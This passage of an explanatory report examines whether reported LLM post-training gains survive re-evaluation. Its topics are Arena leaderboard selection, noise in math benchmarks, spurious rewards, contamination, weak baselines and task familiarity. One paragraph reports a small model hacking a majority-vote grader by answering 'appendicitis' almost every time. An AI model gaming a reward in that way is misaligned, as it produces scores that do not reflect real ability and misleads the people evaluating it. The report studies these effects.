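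*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models. It identified 27 private variants that Meta had tested before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025, and argued that a few large companies could try many versions and publish only the best result. If all 27 had been equally good, with independent errors, the highest score would on average have been about two standard errors too high. To show that luck matters, the researchers submitted the same model twice under different names and got scores 17 points apart.

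They also estimated that Google had received 19.2% of the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with openly available weights had received 29.7% between them. To measure the effect of training on such data, they fine-tuned a model on mixes with different shares of it. Raising the share from 0 to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a fixed set of questions taken from the site. This is an effect of training on the test task, and it is much larger than luck in choosing among similar variants would usually produce.

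Arena's operators disputed several of the figures. They said that private testing was open to all developers and that they publish a score only for a model that its developer releases, so a company can't simply report its best private result. They objected that the paper's simulation of selection treated differences between models as luck, when some variants really are better. They added that ArenaHard uses a language model as its judge, so the fine-tuning result is not a gain on the leaderboard itself. The objection about selection has merit, but a company that tries more variants still has more chances of getting a lucky score.

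Meta announced that Maverick, one of its Llama 4 models, had scored 1417 on the Arena leaderboard, which put it second. Meta said the score came from an "experimental chat version", which was not the version people could download. Arena's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this model to please human voters. When they tested the public version, it ranked 32nd.

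Meta replied that it experiments with many custom variants. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led its generative AI work, denied that the company had trained on test sets and blamed uneven results on early technical problems at the services running the model. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. If he is right, the team gamed the benchmarks deliberately, which is different from hidden overfitting. The episode gives no direct evidence about how Meta or anyone else designs environments.

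### When a benchmark and an environment copy the same job

Developers say they have goals other than public scores. When Anthropic announced Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it wrote that it had optimised somewhat less for mathematics and computer science competition problems and more for the ways businesses use its models. Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) states that the teams building the models had no access to the prompts used for human evaluation, to prevent overfitting. These are the companies' own descriptions, but the companies also have a commercial reason to care about customers' work. A founder told Barber and Denain that laboratories put great weight on what is valuable and can be measured, and expected rapid growth in environments for office tasks such as filing expenses or updating customer records. Companies with their own products, such as the coding tool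 maker Cursor, can also base training tasks on what their users do.

A training task may resemble a benchmark even if nobody copied it. Programmers fix reported bugs and run tests every day. SWE-bench Verified is built from this work, and a developer who had never seen the benchmark might build a very similar training environment. The developers of GLM-5, for instance, had good practical reasons to build environments from real repositories.

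This explanation works better for broad similarities than for arbitrary details. Many jobs involve following precise instructions, but it is hard to see why training tasks based on those jobs would cover exactly the 25 constraint types in IFEval. In that case, the researchers say where their list came from. If an outsider found such a match in the training data of a company that publishes less, they would have good reason to suspect that the company had based its tasks on the benchmark. Finding only bugs and tests in the data would be little evidence of this.

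### What outsiders cannot see

Outsiders can rarely make this comparison, because they don't have the data. Lambert and colleagues noted in November 2024 that none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena had released its post-training data. Outsiders generally don't know which environments a closed laboratory bought or built, how much weight it gave them, which benchmarks it consulted, or how many mixes it rejected. They also can't compare its public scores with its private evaluation results.

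The companies that sell environments may not know either. One founder told Barber and Denain that it would be hard to say how much customers used the environments for reinforcement learning and how much they used them to produce worked examples. Some laboratories have also started building environments in-house, partly to keep their training priorities confidential.

Published scores leave out important choices. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) compared the tables that accompanied four major model releases in one week. On AutomationBench, a test of AI agents, Anthropic reported 26.9% for its model Claude Opus 5, while Meta reported 50.3% for the same model. Marie attributes such gaps to differences in the version of the test, the scoring, the budget, or the tools and instructions around the model. A developer can tune those tools and instructions to a benchmark without changing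 the model.

Outsiders who suspect that selection has inflated a score can't correct for it, because launch announcements normally give only the chosen version's score, not how many versions the developer compared or how much their scores differed.

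## Do reported post-training gains survive re-evaluation?

Outsiders can't rerun a closed company's training, but they can retest methods that researchers have tried on open models. Much of the reported progress in two older fields did not survive similar checks. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, recalls that Henderson and colleagues showed in 2018 that deep RL results depended strongly on details such as network design and reward scale. He also describes how SimPLe seemed to beat an older method, Rainbow, at learning Atari games from little play, until other researchers tuned Rainbow properly and found it much stronger. In metric learning, which trains networks to judge how alike two images are, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim reported in 2020 that several years of claimed advances had brought very little real improvement.

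Researchers have run similar checks on post-training since 2025, mostly with small open models on math problems. Plain RL usually improves a model that has had little post-training. Claims that one RL method works better than another have held up less well, and some gains mostly disappeared once researchers prompted the starting model properly.

### Retesting under the same conditions

Hochlehnert and colleagues found that developers of reasoning models followed no common standard for testing them. Some averaged 64 runs on AIME'24, while others reported a single run. Temperature settings, which control how randomly a model picks its next word, ranged from 0 to 0.7.

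To see how much such choices matter, the researchers tested nine models. Six had about 1.5 billion parameters. These were DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B and five models that developers had made by training it further with RL. The other three had 7 billion parameters and had learned by imitating worked solutions from the much larger DeepSeek-R1.

| What changed | Largest effect on a score |
|---|---|
| Random seed | 15 points |
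| Temperature | 15 points |
| Top-p, which restricts the model to its likelier words | 8 points |
| Computing cluster | 8 points |
| Evaluation software | 4.5 points |

Chance may explain part of the last two effects, because even averages of ten runs on AIME'24 typically vary by a point or two.

For their main comparison, Hochlehnert and colleagues retested published models on six math benchmarks, using the same software and type of processor throughout. They tuned the sampling settings for each model and averaged its scores over ten runs on each of the three smallest benchmarks and three runs on each of the others. The table shows some of the results.

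| Starting model | Version tested | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Starting model | 28.7% | 22.3% | 84.9% |
| | Open-RS3 | 29.7% | 24.7% | 84.2% |
| | FastCuRL | 36.3% | 27.0% | 87.9% |
| | DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 30.3% | 87.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Starting model | 20.7% | 8.7% | 64.3% |
| | Oat-Zero | 28.0% | 8.8% | 79.4% |
| | LIMR | 30.7% | 7.8% | 76.5% |
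| | Qwen's own Instruct version | 15.7% | 10.7% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Starting model | 3.3% | 0.0% | 64.6% |
| | Open-Reasoner-Zero | 19.7% | 15.7% | 83.9% |
| | Qwen's own Instruct version | 12.3% | 7.3% | 77.1% |

The Open-RS developers reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement when they re-evaluated the models. The reported gains were most likely due to noise. On AIME'24, Hochlehnert's team found that the starting model's scores varied between runs by at least as much as the improvements they observed from recent RL methods.

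DeepScaleR's gains survived re-evaluation, at 8.3 points on AIME'24 and 8.0 on AIME'25. FastCuRL gained 7.6 points on AIME'24 but only 4.7 on the newer AIME'25, which Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret as a sign of overfitting. The evidence for this is weak, because the 2.9-point difference between the two gains is no larger than its standard error.

The evidence is stronger for the models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. LIMR gained 10.0 points on AIME'24 and Oat-Zero gained 7.3, but neither measurably outperformed the starting model on AIME'25. AIME'25 is harder, which would shrink a real gain but not remove it. If LIMR had improved the model's odds of success by the same factor on both tests, the AIME'25 score would have risen from 8.7% to about 14%.

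Contamination is a plausible cause. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem and asked it to continue. It completed six of the 30 AIME'24 problems word for word, and none of the AIME'25 problems. Adaptive overfitting may also have contributed, since developers could see AIME'24 scores while they worked.

Open-Reasoner-Zero was the clearest success among the RL models. It beat Qwen's Instruct version, which had been through Qwen's full post-training, on five of the six tests. It also kept most of its lead on AIME'25.

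Supervised fine-tuning gave more lasting gains. OpenThinker, for example, raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 12.3% to 30.5% on AIME'24 and from 7.3% to 26.0% on AIME'25. The comparison with RL is unfair, because OpenThinker learned from the solutions of a far stronger model, while the RL models learned from their own attempts.

Its successor, OpenThinker2, scored much higher on both AIME tests (53.0% and 41.0%) but fell from 88.3% to 81.6% on MATH-500 and from 55.6% to 46.9% on OlympiadBench. Hochlehnert and colleagues blame the selection of training data, and note that the developers' announcement left out the tests on which the model got worse. Because the improvement carried over to AIME'25, it is better explained by training on the test task than by adaptive overfitting. A formatting fault could also have lowered the MATH-500 score, since MATH-500 problems are generally easier than AIME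 problems.

### Random rewards and a low starting score

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) reported the most surprising results in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by RL on mathematics problems, but in most runs the grader didn't check whether answers were right. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

| An attempt earned a reward if | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Its answer was correct | 29.1 points |
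| It agreed with the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 points |
| It matched a particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| A coin toss came up heads | 21.4 points |
| It put an answer in the required box | 13.8 points |

The random and wrong rewards nearly always failed to improve Llama and OLMo models, and made some of them worse. They also helped Qwen little on newer problems. Random rewards raised Qwen's score on AIME'24 by 10.2 points, but on AIME'25 every reward except the one for correct answers changed its score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

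Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so Shao and colleagues looked for the cause of the gains in the training algorithm, GRPO, which limits how far one round of training can change the probability of each token. With the usual limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.02 stops gaining at 0.024. For a token at 0.85, the limit would be 1.02, but a probability can't exceed 1, so the limit never takes effect. Common behaviors therefore have more room to grow than rare ones, even when rewards are random.

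Before training with random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it could not run the code. About 61% of those answers were correct, compared with 28% of the others. The training raised the share of answers with code above 90%. When the researchers turned off clipping, which limits how much each update can change the model, the consistent gains disappeared, though a few runs still improved by chance. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found the same bias in a much simpler problem with two equally good actions, where GRPO favoured whichever action was already more likely.

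If training mainly strengthens a habit, a better prompt might do the same without any training. In 2025 Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular RL papers, including *Spurious Rewards* and others that trained on a single example or rewarded a model's confidence. They compared the scores these papers reported for models before RL with scores from Qwen's official releases and from Hochlehnert and colleagues, whose study Prabhu also worked on. In most of the papers, the score before RL was so low that they couldn't tell how much RL had added. In several, the trained model did worse than the starting model did when properly tested. Chandak and colleagues suggested that the low starting scores came from unsuitable prompts, temperatures, length limits and methods of extracting answers.

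Shao and colleagues reported a starting score of 49.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%. With the higher score as the baseline, the gain from random rewards falls from 21.4 points to 6.5, and the gain from correct rewards falls from 29.1 to 14.2. These smaller gains compare scores from two different set-ups, though, and a better set-up might have raised the trained model's score too.

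Shao and colleagues had tried several prompts themselves:

| Prompt | Score before training | Answers in a readable format |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4% | 78.9% |
| The label "Math Problem" | 55.8% | 72.1% |
| Hochlehnert and colleagues' prompt | 61.6% | 93.1% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo's prompt | 63.2% | 85.4% |
| Meaningless Latin placeholder text | 68.8% | 84.1% |

*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by the Spurious Rewards team, defends the original findings as robust across multiple prompts. The team's results also give some support to the view that the model had learned more than formatting, since even among readable answers, accuracy rises from about 63% with the default prompt to 82% with the placeholder text.

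The critics are largely right about the size of the gain, though, because a weak baseline explains most of the gain from random rewards on MATH-500. The placeholder text alone added 19.4 points, almost as much as training with random rewards. This comparison overstates how well the untrained model does, since the placeholder was the best of five prompts on the same 500 problems and the team found that other irrelevant prompts don't always help. But models trained with three of the prompts reached similar final scores from different starting points, so the measured gain depended heavily on the starting prompt.

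Training with correct rewards still gave a score nearly 10 points higher than the placeholder prompt did. In their revised abstract from February 2026, Shao and colleagues write that random rewards can produce large gains on Qwen that "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

### Had the model already seen the questions?

Wu and colleagues proposed contamination as the main explanation for Qwen's gains from random rewards. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and gave the right answer for 53.6%. The corresponding figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a set of newer problems, neither model completed any. Random rewards might therefore have helped Qwen retrieve memorised answers.

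To test this, they generated arithmetic expressions that no model could have seen and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of them at a time. Correct rewards steadily improved the model's performance. Random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers quickly ruined performance. The comparison with MATH-500 isn't exact, because the answers to these expressions were long decimals and the correct reward gave partial credit for close answers.

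Their results also support the weak-baseline explanation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored much higher on MATH-500 when they removed the standard chat formatting around the question, and most of the apparent gain from RL only brought the model up to that score.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found only a marginal gain on LiveMathBench after training with spurious rewards. The model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, which suggests that it had learned to present its answers properly.

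Contamination doesn't explain every gain. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only 0.4% of the problems in Minerva, another mathematics test, when given the first 60% of each one, so it had probably not memorised their text. Yet in Hochlehnert and colleagues' comparison, LIMR and Oat-Zero raised the model's Minerva score from 17.3% to about 35%. Qwen's own Instruct version also scored 35.0%, so RL may have brought out skills that ordinary post-training would have brought out too.

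In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models as well, and calculate that GRPO's limit is too weak to provide a useful signal. They argue that random rewards harm a model less if it is usually right, because it makes fewer wrong attempts that could be rewarded by chance. However, they tested mainly on MATH-500.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, avoided contamination by using newly generated arithmetic problems. They took two versions of the same OLMo model, one from the end of pretraining and one from early in the next stage, midtraining. They had each version produce a set of attempts, then trained both versions on each set with the same random rewards. They repeated this 16 times.

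| Attempts came from | Version trained | Starting score | Average gain | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| End of pretraining | Early midtraining | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Early midtraining | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Early midtraining | Early midtraining | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

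Both versions learned from identical attempts and rewards, so the quality of the attempts can't explain why the later version improved more. The midtraining data included material aimed at particular tasks, which is close to training on the test task, and this preparation may have made the model respond to almost any RL. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The best of 32 runs still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, no run rose above 23%.

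These results also show that reporting only the best run can greatly overstate the typical gain. In the second row of the table, the best run gained 66.5 points, while the average gain was 4.5. Mao and colleagues define what a model can reach through training by its expected performance, but their most striking figures are for the best runs. The large variation between runs may also explain why Wu and colleagues saw unstable training and no reliable gain.

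*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on faulty graders, treats the cause of the spurious-reward results as an open question because the studies used different prompts, models and limits on training. On MATH-500, a weak baseline and contamination probably both contributed. Neither involves a developer choosing among versions by their scores, so these results aren't good evidence of adaptive overfitting.

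### Comparing data policies over twelve seeds

Choosing training data is closer to the decisions that environment developers make. *DataFlex-RL* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 11 published or adapted policies for choosing data improve on plain RL. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 15,000 mathematics, logic and science problems, with five attempts at each problem, and kept everything except the data policy the same. Each policy used the same 12 random seeds. The overall score averaged 12 tests, weighting the three subjects equally.

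Plain RL raised the overall score from 42.0% to 49.8%, a gain of 7.76 points (95% CI 7.28 to 8.25). The policies added little or nothing to that gain.

| Kind of policy | Number tested | Average difference from control | Clearly better than control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on only some of the attempts | 4 | −0.90 to +0.08 points | 0 |
| Giving some attempts or words more weight | 4 | −0.86 to −0.02 points | 0 |
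| Changing the mix of subjects during training | 3 | +0.16 to +0.61 points | 0 |

In the first two groups, only a difficulty filter scored above its control, by 0.08 points (interval −0.67 to +0.82). The best changing mix of the three subjects scored 0.61 points above a fixed, equal mix, but slightly below the plain RL runs in the main comparison. Those runs also used the subjects equally and averaged 0.77 points more than the fixed mix, so two nearly identical controls differed by more than any policy gained over its control.

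Noise is a good explanation for these results. The selection policy that kept the half of the attempts with the largest advantages, positive or negative, led after three seeds but scored below plain RL after 12. Scores typically varied by about 1.1 points from one seed to the next, so after three seeds the best of eight equally good policies would look about 0.9 points better than it really was, on average.

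Liang and colleagues also showed that the choice of tests can change which model ranks first. They ranked nine versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by two averages, either of which a team could properly report: one over all 12 tests, and one over five mathematics tests and a science test. The rankings had a correlation of −0.33, and the top two versions on one list were different from the top two on the other. Each version had only three seeds, so noise could account for some of the disagreement. But the smaller set contained no logic tests, and one version did best on logic and worst on science.

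Software errors can change scores by more than any of these differences. An earlier version of the evaluation program silently gave Llama models zero on mathematics tests it didn't support. It produced overall scores of 14% to 16%, compared with a corrected score of 21.1% after plain RL.

Given this comparison, a one-point advantage over three seeds is weak evidence for a new data policy. The comparison doesn't prove that the policies are useless, because several intervals allow for an improvement of about a point, all runs were short (300 training steps), and other settings might suit some policies better.

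### From small open models to frontier models

These studies tested models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and academic groups trained many of them with little computing power. Plain RL worked in most of the careful comparisons, including on Llama-3.1-8B, which gained 10.25 points in Liang and colleagues' tests. The failures mostly concern smaller claims that a particular reward or data policy adds to the gains from ordinary training, so they don't suggest that the large gains of frontier models are an illusion.

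Noise is also a problem for frontier models, because 30 questions are a small sample however large the model is. A low starting score is probably a smaller problem for frontier developers. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen's Instruct versions, which had already been through RL, hardly improved with any reward, even a correct one. A developer that starts with a well-trained model has probably already made most of the easy gains from formatting. Contamination could be worse for frontier models, because larger models tend to memorize more of their training text.

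The findings about data policies are harder to extend. In Liang and colleagues' tests on a 14-billion-parameter model, the difficulty filter added 1.20 points and one of the changing mixes added 1.43. These gains were among the largest in the study and might mean that such policies help larger models more, but they rest on only three seeds.

More importantly, all the policies worked with the same 15,000 problems. A frontier developer can commission thousands of environments of a kind it has never used, as the calendar team did for Python repairs, and that could change a model's abilities far more than reweighting old problems.

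The effect of that choice is hard to measure by re-evaluating frontier models. Researchers could correct the claims about Qwen because they could test the starting model themselves. Companies with closed models rarely release the model they started from, so outsiders can check a new model's announced score but not how much of it came from the latest round of training.

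## How much of a gain is familiarity with the kind of task tested?

Outsiders usually don't know how much practice a model has had at the kind of task a test contains. They can reduce the effect of differences in practice by giving every model the same practice before comparing scores, a procedure known as train-before-test. In experiments with open models, equal practice removed most of the lead that newer models had over older ones, and most of the lead that many fine-tuned models had over the models they started from. It is harder to tell what produced those leads, because practice can teach a model both the format of a test and some of its subject.

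### Older and newer models

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared 56 base models, which are models that have completed pretraining but not post-training. They used two tests: GSM8K and MMLU, which asks multiple-choice questions on many subjects. They divided the models at November 2023, because developers' reports from about that time began to mention practices such as adding instructions and answers to the pretraining data. They then fitted this equation to the scores:

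accuracy = *r* + α × max(0, log *C* − *c*) + θ*N*

Here *r* is the accuracy of random guessing, *C* is pretraining compute, and *c* is the value of log *C* at which models begin to do better than guessing. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute. This lead was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

The researchers then fine-tuned all the models on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks' training sets for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Afterwards the gap was about half a point on each test and not statistically significant. The older models had improved a great deal and the newer ones much less. Before fine-tuning, the Pythia models had scored no better than chance at any size, while the newer Qwen 1.5 models looked far superior. Afterwards, the two families'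 scores rose with computation in much the same way.

As a check, the researchers tried to create such a lead themselves by fine-tuning copies of the older models on the same material and comparing them with the originals. The copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, but the lead disappeared after both groups were fine-tuned further.

Another experiment changed only the format of the questions. Two other tests, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, normally don't list the possible answers. The evaluation program instead takes the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. The researchers rewrote both tests in MMLU's style, with four lettered options, and rewrote MMLU without listed options.

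| Test | Gap between newer and older models | Gap after equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge, options not listed | 0.1 points | |
| ARC Challenge, options listed | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag, options not listed | 1.2 points | |
| HellaSwag, options listed | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |
| MMLU, options not listed | 0.8 points | |
| MMLU, options listed | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |

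The newer models had a clear lead only when they could see the answer options, so memorised questions and greater knowledge are unlikely explanations. The newer models were mainly better at choosing between lettered answers, a skill MMLU was not meant to measure.

The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because it has no comparable check. Training on 600,000 mathematics problems can teach a model a lot of arithmetic, so the older models may have learned what the newer ones had learned earlier. In that case, the newer models' lead was a real difference in ability, though fairly little training could remove it. As released, the newer models would still have been better at arithmetic.

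Part of the gap also remained after equal practice on some harder tests. It fell from 3.6 points to 2.4 on MMLU-Pro, and from 1.6 to 1.3 on the hardest problems in MATH. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that their training material didn't match these tests closely enough. For instance, MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, while most of the training questions had four. When the researchers removed six wrong options from each MMLU-Pro question, fine-tuning reduced the gap from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was no longer significant. They didn't run a similar check for MATH, so newer models may have been slightly better at difficult mathematics. All 56 models date from mid-2024 or earlier, and these effects may differ in size for current ones.

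### Do tests agree after equal practice?

If unequal practice distorts scores, different tests should also rank models differently, because each model will have had more practice for some tests than for others. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, checked this with 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model separately for each benchmark, on up to 50,000 examples from that benchmark's training set, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models.

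They measured agreement between two rankings with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The average τ between two benchmarks rose from 0.52 before the fine-tuning to 0.76 afterwards. Ignoring ties, this means that the average share of model pairs ranked in the same order on both benchmarks rose from 76% to 88%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For the two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MathQA, τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

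These results support the idea that unequal preparation causes much of the disagreement between tests, but agreement doesn't prove that the tests measure the right thing. The largest models had about 200 times as many parameters as the smallest, so once every model has had the same practice, size and pretraining may determine most of the ranking on any test. Zhang and colleagues found that a single factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores after this practice. They describe the result as a ranking of models' potential and recommend it to people who plan to adapt a model to their own task. Direct testing is still the better guide for people who want to use a model as it is.

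### Practice without a training set

Many benchmarks have no training set, and the choice of a substitute can affect the result. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small model on 1,000 examples from each of four sources and found that its MATH-500 score varied by more than 16 points. They therefore developed a method that uses the benchmark's own questions but almost none of its answers:

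1. They pick one question with a known answer and train the model on it by RL, which teaches it the format.
2. They give the model the remaining questions without answers. It makes 32 attempts at each, and the program treats the most common final answer as correct.
3. Attempts that gave this answer earn a reward, and RL makes them more probable.
4. They test the trained model on the same questions.

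Suppose 14 of the 32 attempts at a problem give the answer 12, nine give 15, and the rest are spread across other answers. The 14 attempts earn the reward whether or not 12 is right, so the second stage gives the model no outside information about the correct answers.

Wang and Heckel applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions of it that other teams had fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning. In published scores, the fine-tuned versions led the base model by an average of 27 points. After the extra training, the gap nearly vanished, and the base model did better than several of the fine-tuned versions. The gap also shrank for a Llama model, though less completely. On MATH-500, a version trained with the Oat-Zero recipe led its base model by 49.4 points before the extra training and by 5.8 points after it.

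The initial gaps are probably too large. Wang and Heckel took the direct scores from earlier papers, and a poor prompt can greatly reduce a base model's score, as re-evaluations of the Qwen results showed. The Llama base model rose from a reported 0.6% on MATH-500 to 40.5% after the extra training, so it must have been able to solve many more problems than it did in the original test. Some of the 27 points may reflect a bad set-up for the base model rather than anything its fine-tuned versions had learned.

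DeepSeek-R1-Distill kept a consistent advantage. It was trained to imitate a larger model's solutions, and it could have learned methods from them that the base model lacked. The experiment may have understated its lead, because answers were limited to 3,072 tokens and models of this type tend to write long ones.

### Does the extra training add ability?

To find out whether training on a test's own questions makes a model overfit the test, Wang and Heckel divided MATH-500 at random, trained 11 models on 250 of its questions, and tested them on the other 250. The models scored almost as well on the unused half as on the half they had trained on. This training therefore doesn't produce much adaptive overfitting on this benchmark, and the gains carry over to other questions of the same kind.

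The split-half check can't show whether the models learned a format or some mathematics, because either would help on the second half too. It also can't rule out an effect of contamination, because any MATH-500 problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorised would be spread across both halves. The check covered only MATH-500, and AIME would be easier to overfit because it had only 60 problems over the two years tested.

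Another difficulty is that many of the fine-tuned versions had also been through RL on mathematics problems. One would expect the base model to catch up after RL whether RL teaches only a format or teaches reasoning. The best argument for familiarity is that the base model caught up after seeing one correct answer, while the other versions had generally been trained on thousands of problems with answers. So Wang and Heckel have good evidence that these recipes added little beyond what brief practice can bring out. Their stronger suggestion, that many reported gains are not gains in reasoning at all, remains open.

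Unfamiliarity can also make a model look worse than it is. Wang and Heckel tested this on a medical benchmark in which a model diagnoses a patient from their history, examination results and scan reports. Their method raised the score of Gemma-3-1B from 21.9% to 42.3% and that of MedGemma-3-4B, a medical model, from 69.4% to 86%. Without the first stage, however, another small model learned to answer "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time. It had hacked the grader, which rewards attempts that match the majority answer, by giving the same answer almost every time.

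The method also doesn't suit programming, where a majority vote is of little use because two correct programs rarely match. Researchers couldn't use it to measure how much of the calendar team's 15-point gain came from familiarity with short Python repairs.

### Training on the test questions themselves

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, approached the question from the opposite direction. They trained one copy of a model by RL on a benchmark's training questions and another on its test questions, with the correct answers available to the grader in both cases. They then tested both copies on the test questions and calculated what they call the Oracle Performance Gap:

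gap = (score after training on the test − score after training on the training set) / score after training on the test

The gap was close to zero for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on all four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Before RL | RL on training questions | RL on test questions | Oracle Performance Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8% | 74.0% | 74.0% | −0.05% |
| GSM8K | 88.4% | 91.7% | 91.9% | 0.16% |
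| DeepScaler | 35.7% | 42.4% | 42.6% | 0.66% |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 52.2% | 75.2% | 75.6% | 0.53% |

The researchers found similarly small gaps with a smaller Qwen model, a Llama model and a different RL algorithm. Supervised fine-tuning produced a much larger gap on MATH. The copy trained to imitate the test answers scored 64.2%, while the one trained to imitate worked solutions to the training questions scored 42.0%. The model scored 68.8% without any of this training, so fine-tuning made it worse in both cases, which makes the comparison with RL hard to interpret.

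The gap may be small partly because RL gives the model little information about each question. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on the whole answer, whereas this RL set-up only gave it feedback on whether each attempt was right. That feedback does little to help the model memorise an answer it never produces.

In the experiment's short RL runs, seeing the particular test questions brought almost no benefit beyond practice on similar ones. A team that uses the test questions only to compare a few versions may therefore gain little too, though a team that keeps the best of 20 versions also benefits from luck in the scores, which the experiment didn't measure.

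Chen and colleagues conclude instead that a near-zero gap reveals a weakness in the benchmarks. They argue that a test can't measure generalisation well if a model gains nothing from seeing it in advance. Yet a model that had learned mathematics thoroughly from the training questions would also produce a gap of zero. A near-zero gap could therefore reflect either broad learning or narrow practice at one kind of question, and only tests of a different kind can distinguish them.

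The researchers grouped about 45,000 problems by the similarity of their text and trained models on 2,000 closely related ones. They then tested the models on five sets of 80 problems, each set less similar to the training problems than the one before.

| Distance from the training problems | Change for the 3B model | Change for the 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Closest | +2.25 points | +7.25 points |
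| Second | +1.25 points | +6.50 points |
| Third | 0.00 points | +5.00 points |
| Fourth | −1.00 points | +1.25 points |
| Farthest | −3.75 points | −2.50 points |

The benefit shrank steadily as the test problems became less similar to the training problems, which is what narrow practice would produce. The losses on the least similar problems are less certain, since 2.5 points on 80 problems amounts to two problems. The 2,000 training problems were also unusually uniform by design, and a more varied set would probably help on a wider range of problems.

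In another test, the researchers changed a mathematical rule in each problem, such as the order of operations, and asked the models to apply the new rule. The 7B model's accuracy fell from 74.8% on ordinary problems to 41.2%. This shows that the model often kept to familiar rules, but it is unclear whether RL caused this, because the researchers did not report the model's score before RL.

### Instruction following as a worked case

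Precise instruction following allows an unusually clear comparison because researchers know what the training tasks contained and how they differ from the test. The Tülu 3 team wrote training instructions covering all 25 types of constraint in IFEval. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, which works the same way but has 58 other constraints, such as requiring two statements for every question in the reply.

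Many leading models, including some with only 2 billion parameters, scored above 80% on IFEval, but GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval's constraints. The difference in scores is weak evidence for this, because they deliberately chose difficult constraints for IFBench. Comparing gains on the two tests instead of scores avoids this problem.

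The IFBench developers trained a Tülu 3 model by RL on IFEval's 25 constraints and 29 new ones, none of which appear in IFBench. The Olmo 3 developers later used RL on a mixed set that also included mathematics, code and general chat. The table gives results for both, along with scores on AlpacaEval 2, which measures the quality of ordinary chat replies.

| Model | Stage | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
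|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | Before RL | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| | Original RL, as released | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 |
| | RL on 54 constraints only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | Before RL | 75.9 | 28.3 | |
| | RL on a mixed set | 88.2 | 41.6 | |

RL on the 54 constraints raised the Tülu model's score by 11.1 points on IFEval and by 19.1 on IFBench, whose constraints it had never practised. These gains aren't directly comparable, because IFEval left the model less room to improve. Its odds of success rose by a factor of about 2.8 on IFEval and 2.4 on IFBench, so most of the improvement carried over to the unfamiliar constraints. The corresponding factors for the Olmo model were 2.4 and 1.8, so somewhat less carried over.

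IFBench isn't a fully independent check on these models. Pyatkin and colleagues designed their 29 training constraints to cover skills that models lacked, such as counting and copying text from the prompt, both of which are also IFBench categories. The test's constraints were new to the models, but training still prepared the models for the kinds of skill tested.

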